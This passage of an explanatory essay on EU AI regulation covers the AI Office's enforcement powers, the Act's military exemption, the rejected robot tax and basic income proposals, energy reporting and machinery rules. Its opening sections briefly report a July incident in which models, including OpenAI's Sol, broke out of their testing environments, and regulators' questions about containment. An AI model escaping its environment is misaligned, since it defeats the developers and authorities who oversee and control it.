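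The code's drafters doubted that the AI Office was ready. In July 2025, they wrote that nobody there was responsible for tracking the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit and 100 people in the office's safety unit. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

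The AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes, have models recalled and impose fines since 2 August 2026. It still prefers informal talks and uses these powers when talks are not enough. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said one subject of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

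The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

The companies may have a defence, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the act doesn't cover testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it does, because they count a model's life from the start of its main training run and require developers to report cyberattacks related to a model as serious incidents. Signatories of the code have also promised to manage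 systemic risks during development, whatever courts decide about the definition.

Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians think OpenAI had to report the July incident, which it did, but they warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. The models that broke out in July included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. An escape by a model that its developer has not yet released would be harder to bring under the act, and developers do much of their testing for dangerous abilities before release.

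## Weapons, jobs, energy use and physical robots

A recital on loss of control over AI was deleted, but developers of the leading models now have to assess that danger. Few advisers doubted that autonomous weapons, job losses, energy use and physical robots deserved attention, yet the AI Act still has few rules on any of them. This has more to do with the EU's powers, party politics and older laws than with doubts about the technology.

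### Weapons

The AI HLEG listed lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns. In September 2018 Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It noted that EU forces operated no such weapons, so the ban would be preemptive for them.

The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution avoided military uses. Its general principles covered only robots "for civil use". In paragraph 64, Parliament asked only that the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, also apply to robots. Mady Delvaux's draft of the resolution also included a model licence that forbade users from turning a robot into a weapon.

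Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The legal argument for excluding military AI from the AI Act starts from the rule that the EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence falls under the common foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide unanimously and the treaty rules out legislative acts. The Commission based the AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise national rules for the single market, and a weapons ban is hard to present as a single-market rule. Legislators added in recital 24 that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

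A practical argument is also that the duties for high-risk systems protect health and safety, so they make little sense for a missile whose purpose is to kill. But this argument does not count against an outright ban, which requires no risk assessment.

Critics such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a campaign group, objected most strongly to the exemption for national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes, and Parliament kept that wording in 2023. The governments in the Council added defence and national security, and the final text included both.

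The critics could cite an October 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The laws at issue forced telephone and internet companies to store data about their customers. The court distinguished such laws from measures that a state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies. A company that sells surveillance software is a business in the single market, so on this reasoning the treaty does not obviously exempt it from EU law.

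The wording of Article 2(3) supports the critics. Its first sentence already excludes everything outside the scope of EU law. If the treaty put all national security software beyond that scope, legislators would not have needed a separate exemption for it.

Other laws show that the EU can sometimes make rules about weapons. A 2009 directive used the EU's single-market power to simplify the transfer of defence products between member states. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, adopted in April 2021, the same month the Commission proposed the AI Act, bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over attacks on people. This binding rule covers a danger the AI Act leaves out, but governments remain free to spend their own money on such weapons.

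Suppose a company sells the same live face recognition program to a police force and an intelligence service. The police may use it only within the limits of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, while the intelligence service may use it for national security without any of the act's duties. If the service later lends the program to the police for ordinary investigations, the act applies to that use. But outsiders would find it difficult to check a secret service's purpose.

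The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a third but left the exemption unchanged. The treaty is a good explanation for the lack of a general ban on autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one for exempting companies that supply intelligence services.

### Jobs

Delvaux wanted Parliament to prepare for the possibility that robots would take over much of the work people do. If that happened and governments went on taxing mainly wages, they would have less money for pensions and benefits. In her draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), she suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could take this into account in taxes and social security contributions. The annex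 would have obliged them to disclose three things:

- the number of smart robots they used
- the social security contributions they saved by using robots instead of staff
- the amount and share of their revenue that came from robots and AI

She also wanted all member states to consider seriously a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

In its January 2017 report, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee weakened the passage on basic income but added a possible tax on robots. The tax, or a fee for using robots, would help pay for supporting and retraining workers who lost their jobs.

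| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Member states should seriously consider it | One topic for a wider debate | Gone |
| Robot tax | Only a concern about the current basis of taxation | Parliament should have the idea examined | Gone |
| Company reporting for tax and social security | Possible duty, with a list of disclosures | No longer in the paragraph on social security | Gone |
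| Warning that robots may take over much human work | Included | Included, with a warning that new jobs may not make up for lost ones | Gone |
| Study of what automation could do to social security | Not requested | Requested | Kept |

The full Parliament voted separately on the two most disputed ideas on 16 February 2017. Basic Income News (2017), a site that follows the campaign for basic income, reports that members rejected the passage on basic income by 328 votes to 286, with 8 abstentions, and the robot tax by 302 to 288, with 22 abstentions. The site quotes the stronger wording of the 2016 draft, but by the time of the vote the committee was asking only for a debate, so Parliament declined even to call for a debate.

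Members removed other sentences along with the two proposals. According to Reda (2017), a member who sat with the Greens, conservatives wanted to delete a whole clause because it mentioned basic income. The clause also called for a debate on new employment models and on whether tax and welfare systems could last. Members also removed the warning about lost jobs, which was in the recital on the robot tax. They kept a milder recital, according to which robots might not automatically replace workers, though low-skilled jobs were more vulnerable.

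The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), whose Polish title means "Civil law rules on robotics", is a transcript of the previous day's speeches and records the reasons given against a robot tax. Kaja Kallas, speaking for the industry committee, said the tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers abroad, so that Europeans would use robots but no longer create them. Michał Boni, for the civil liberties committee, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition.

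Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal who spoke for the internal market committee, told members to reject the belief that robots would "steal everyone's job", which she called simply untrue. She urged them to keep to "the current realities" of robots.

That was a reply to a much stronger claim than the report made. The committee had written that robots *may* take over a large part of human work. Delvaux told the same debate that studies disagreed and that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. She wanted Parliament to prepare for several scenarios because many citizens were worried, and she did not want members to end the debate before it began. Ádám Kósa, speaking for the employment committee, also feared that new jobs in robotics would not make up for the losses.

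Parliament had little evidence on either side about how robots would affect jobs. The report cited robot sales, which had grown by an average of 17 per cent a year between 2010 and 2014, but sales figures do not measure how many workers the robots replaced. The Commission's Carlos Moedas cited a 2015 study by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, which found that companies using many robots were less likely to move production to low-wage countries. This is evidence that robots can keep some jobs in Europe, but not of what happens to total employment when machines can do many more kinds of work. Given that uncertainty, it was reasonable to ask for a debate.

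The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, welcomed the rejection of the tax, which it said would have harmed competitiveness and employment (Insurance Journal, 2017). In EU Reporter (2017), Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" of Liberals, Christian Democrats and Conservatives for refusing to consider possible harm to the labour market. Eight members switching sides would have saved the tax.

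The law that Parliament requested would not have included a robot tax even if the vote had gone the other way. Delvaux wanted the Commission to base that law on Article 114, the single-market power, whose second paragraph excludes tax provisions and rules on the rights and interests of employees. An EU tax would have needed the agreement of every government. This limit helps to explain why nothing similar appeared in the AI Act, which rests mainly on the same article. It doesn't explain the vote, because none of the members who spoke for the committees mentioned it.

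The act classes software that selects applicants, allocates tasks or monitors performance as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such software. The act has no article protecting people whose jobs AI replaces.

### Energy use

Delvaux's 2016 draft had no section on energy. The environment committee asked Parliament to limit the ecological footprint of robots, and its rapporteur, Cristian-Silviu Buşoi, thanked Delvaux in the debate for including the committee's ideas. Paragraph 47 of the resolution calls for energy efficiency, renewable energy, little waste and repairable robots. Members also expected robots to help the environment, for instance by letting farmers use less fertiliser and water.

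The AI HLEG shifted the focus from robots to software. Its 2018 draft had no environmental requirement, but the final 2019 guidelines made "societal and environmental well-being" one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group asked developers to critically examine the energy they used in training and to choose less harmful options. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission reduced the environmental requirement to an example of what companies might include in voluntary codes of conduct.

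Parliament's 2023 text would have required developers of foundation models to use technical standards to reduce their consumption of energy and other resources. They would also have had to design models so that people could measure and record this consumption. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to make similar records possible. But the duty to reduce consumption would have begun only when the standards existed, so the standards bodies could have delayed it for years.

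Negotiators on the AI Act kept a requirement to document energy use but dropped a requirement to reduce it. Under Annex XI, the developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's "known or estimated energy consumption" and give the figure to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The public has no right to see it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

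If a developer does not know how much energy its model consumed, it may estimate the figure from the computing resources. The Commission's example of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk, requires about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Such a chip draws up to 700 watts, or 0.7 kilowatts:

5.6 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 3.9 million kilowatt-hours

Cooling and the rest of the computer hardware would add to that. The chips alone would use as much electricity in training as about 1,100 households use in a year, at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. Developers already need the number of operations to find out whether they have reached the threshold, so the estimate takes them very little extra work.

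The calculation covers only training, but a popular model also uses electricity for every answer. On the form in the code of practice, developers report the energy used in training, but for answering they report only how much computation a benchmark test required. The AI Office could therefore have a good figure for the energy used to develop a model without knowing how much electricity is used to answer its users.

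The Commission must ask the standards bodies for ways to develop general-purpose models with less energy. By August 2028 it must report on their progress and consider whether binding measures are necessary. Unlike Parliament's time horizon for robots, this review has a deadline and a responsible body. The EU's 2026 amendment changed neither Annex XI nor this review.

Any explanation of why negotiators dropped the duty is partly guesswork. Parliament had itself admitted that the necessary standards did not exist, and the Council had not asked for any such duty. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already required operators of larger data centres to report their energy use, so negotiators could reasonably have thought that it covered the problem. But a data centre's total does not show how much electricity each model used, so customers cannot use it to choose the one that uses less.

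Legislators also left the environment out of the definition of systemic risk, so an environmental harm would count only if it also caused a harm the definition names, such as one to public health. The code's four compulsory risks do not include energy use either.

### Physical robots

The debate began with machines that move among people, but the AI Act is mostly about software. One explanation is that the EU already had laws for robots, including the Machinery Directive of 2006, as Moedas reminded members in the 2017 debate. In June 2023 the EU replaced that directive with the Machinery Regulation, which will fully apply from January 2027.

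In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), Tobias Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, calls the new regulation a limited and conservative response to Parliament's request. The regulation does not use the word "robot". It covers machines in general, sets some new requirements for machines that move by themselves or change their behaviour by learning, and excludes weapons and certain vehicles. Mahler also observes that robots have spread through public places more slowly than people expected in 2017, which may have made a special law seem less urgent.

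His main example is a service robot that travels through a hospital and meets patients and staff. The manufacturer must assess the dangers before sale, including those that may arise as the robot learns. The robot must either stay in a fixed zone, such as the corridor between the pharmacy and the laboratory, or be able to detect obstacles. A human supervisor must be able to remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. If the robot learns, its design must keep it within a defined task and space and allow people to correct it. It must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year.

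These rules would help with the supermarket robot that learned to pass close behind people, though perhaps not enough. It did this on the pavement during a delivery, so it stayed within its permitted task and space. The manufacturer's duty to assess what the robot might learn is more relevant. So is the record, which a court could use to find out why the robot came so close. According to Mahler, however, the regulation provides for these data only so that authorities can check compliance, and an injured person would need another law to get them.

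Mahler also finds practical gaps in the safety rules. Buyers, not manufacturers, often decide where a robot goes and what it does. A hospital may also add an arm or update the software, which means the robot's defined task and space must change too. The regulation requires a means of supervision but does not specify when somebody must be supervising. He expects technical standards and instructions for use to supply much of the missing detail.

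More broadly, he argues that a safe robot can still be bad to live with. Its cameras may record patients without their consent, and patients may have no say in whether a robot takes part in their treatment. He wants future laws to protect people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination, particularly in health care.

In her draft, Delvaux thought that "soft impacts" on human dignity might be difficult to estimate, and she warned that replacing people with robots could "dehumanise" care. In paragraph 32 of the resolution, the European Parliament kept that warning but added that robots could take over routine tasks and give carers more time for their patients. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs depends on whether the care home keeps its staff, which a safety inspector cannot know when examining the robot before sale.

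The law also has no rule on emotional attachment to robots, which Parliament singled out in paragraph 3. Mahler does read the Machinery Regulation's duty to assess risks as covering psychological stress, for example when a tall machine frightens a patient. But one requirement may even encourage attachment. Where relevant, a learning machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for instance with words, gestures or facial expressions, and Mahler notes that this treats robots as somewhat human. A lonely patient may find it harder to remember that a robot with a friendly face is a machine.

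The AI Act covers some of what the Machinery Regulation leaves out. Its ban on exploiting people's weaknesses applies to software in robots, as does its ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Mahler therefore thought it acceptable that the Machinery Regulation protects only safety. He opposed a single law for robots for the time being, and cited Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to legislate step by step.

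### What the 2026 amendment changed for machinery

When Mahler wrote, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act both applied to certain robots. If a robot's safety functions depended on machine learning that continued to change its behaviour, the Machinery Regulation required an outside inspection. That made the AI high-risk under the AI Act, so the manufacturer had to comply with both laws. Both covered human oversight and record-keeping, but the details differed. For instance, the AI Act required companies to keep logs for at least six months, compared with a year under the Machinery Regulation.

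The European Union's amendment ended this arrangement by moving machinery from one part of the AI Act's Annex I to another, where most of the act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on accidents at work, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

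This is a sensible simplification if the new requirements are as strict as the old ones. Legislators listed what the Commission must carry over, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They also required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Nobody can judge whether the new rules provide that protection until the Commission has adopted them.

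The list does not include Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that *use* high-risk AI. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and, if they are employers, inform their workers. Under the original act, a hospital whose robot was high-risk only because of its learning safety functions would have had these duties. The amendment seems to remove them, unless the Commission goes beyond the list. This widens the gap in the area that worried Mahler most, how people use robots after buying them.

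The amendment affects only AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. If a hospital's robot also reads patients' emotions, the emotion-reading software remains high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III lists that use. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to control the robot keeps its duties as a model developer.
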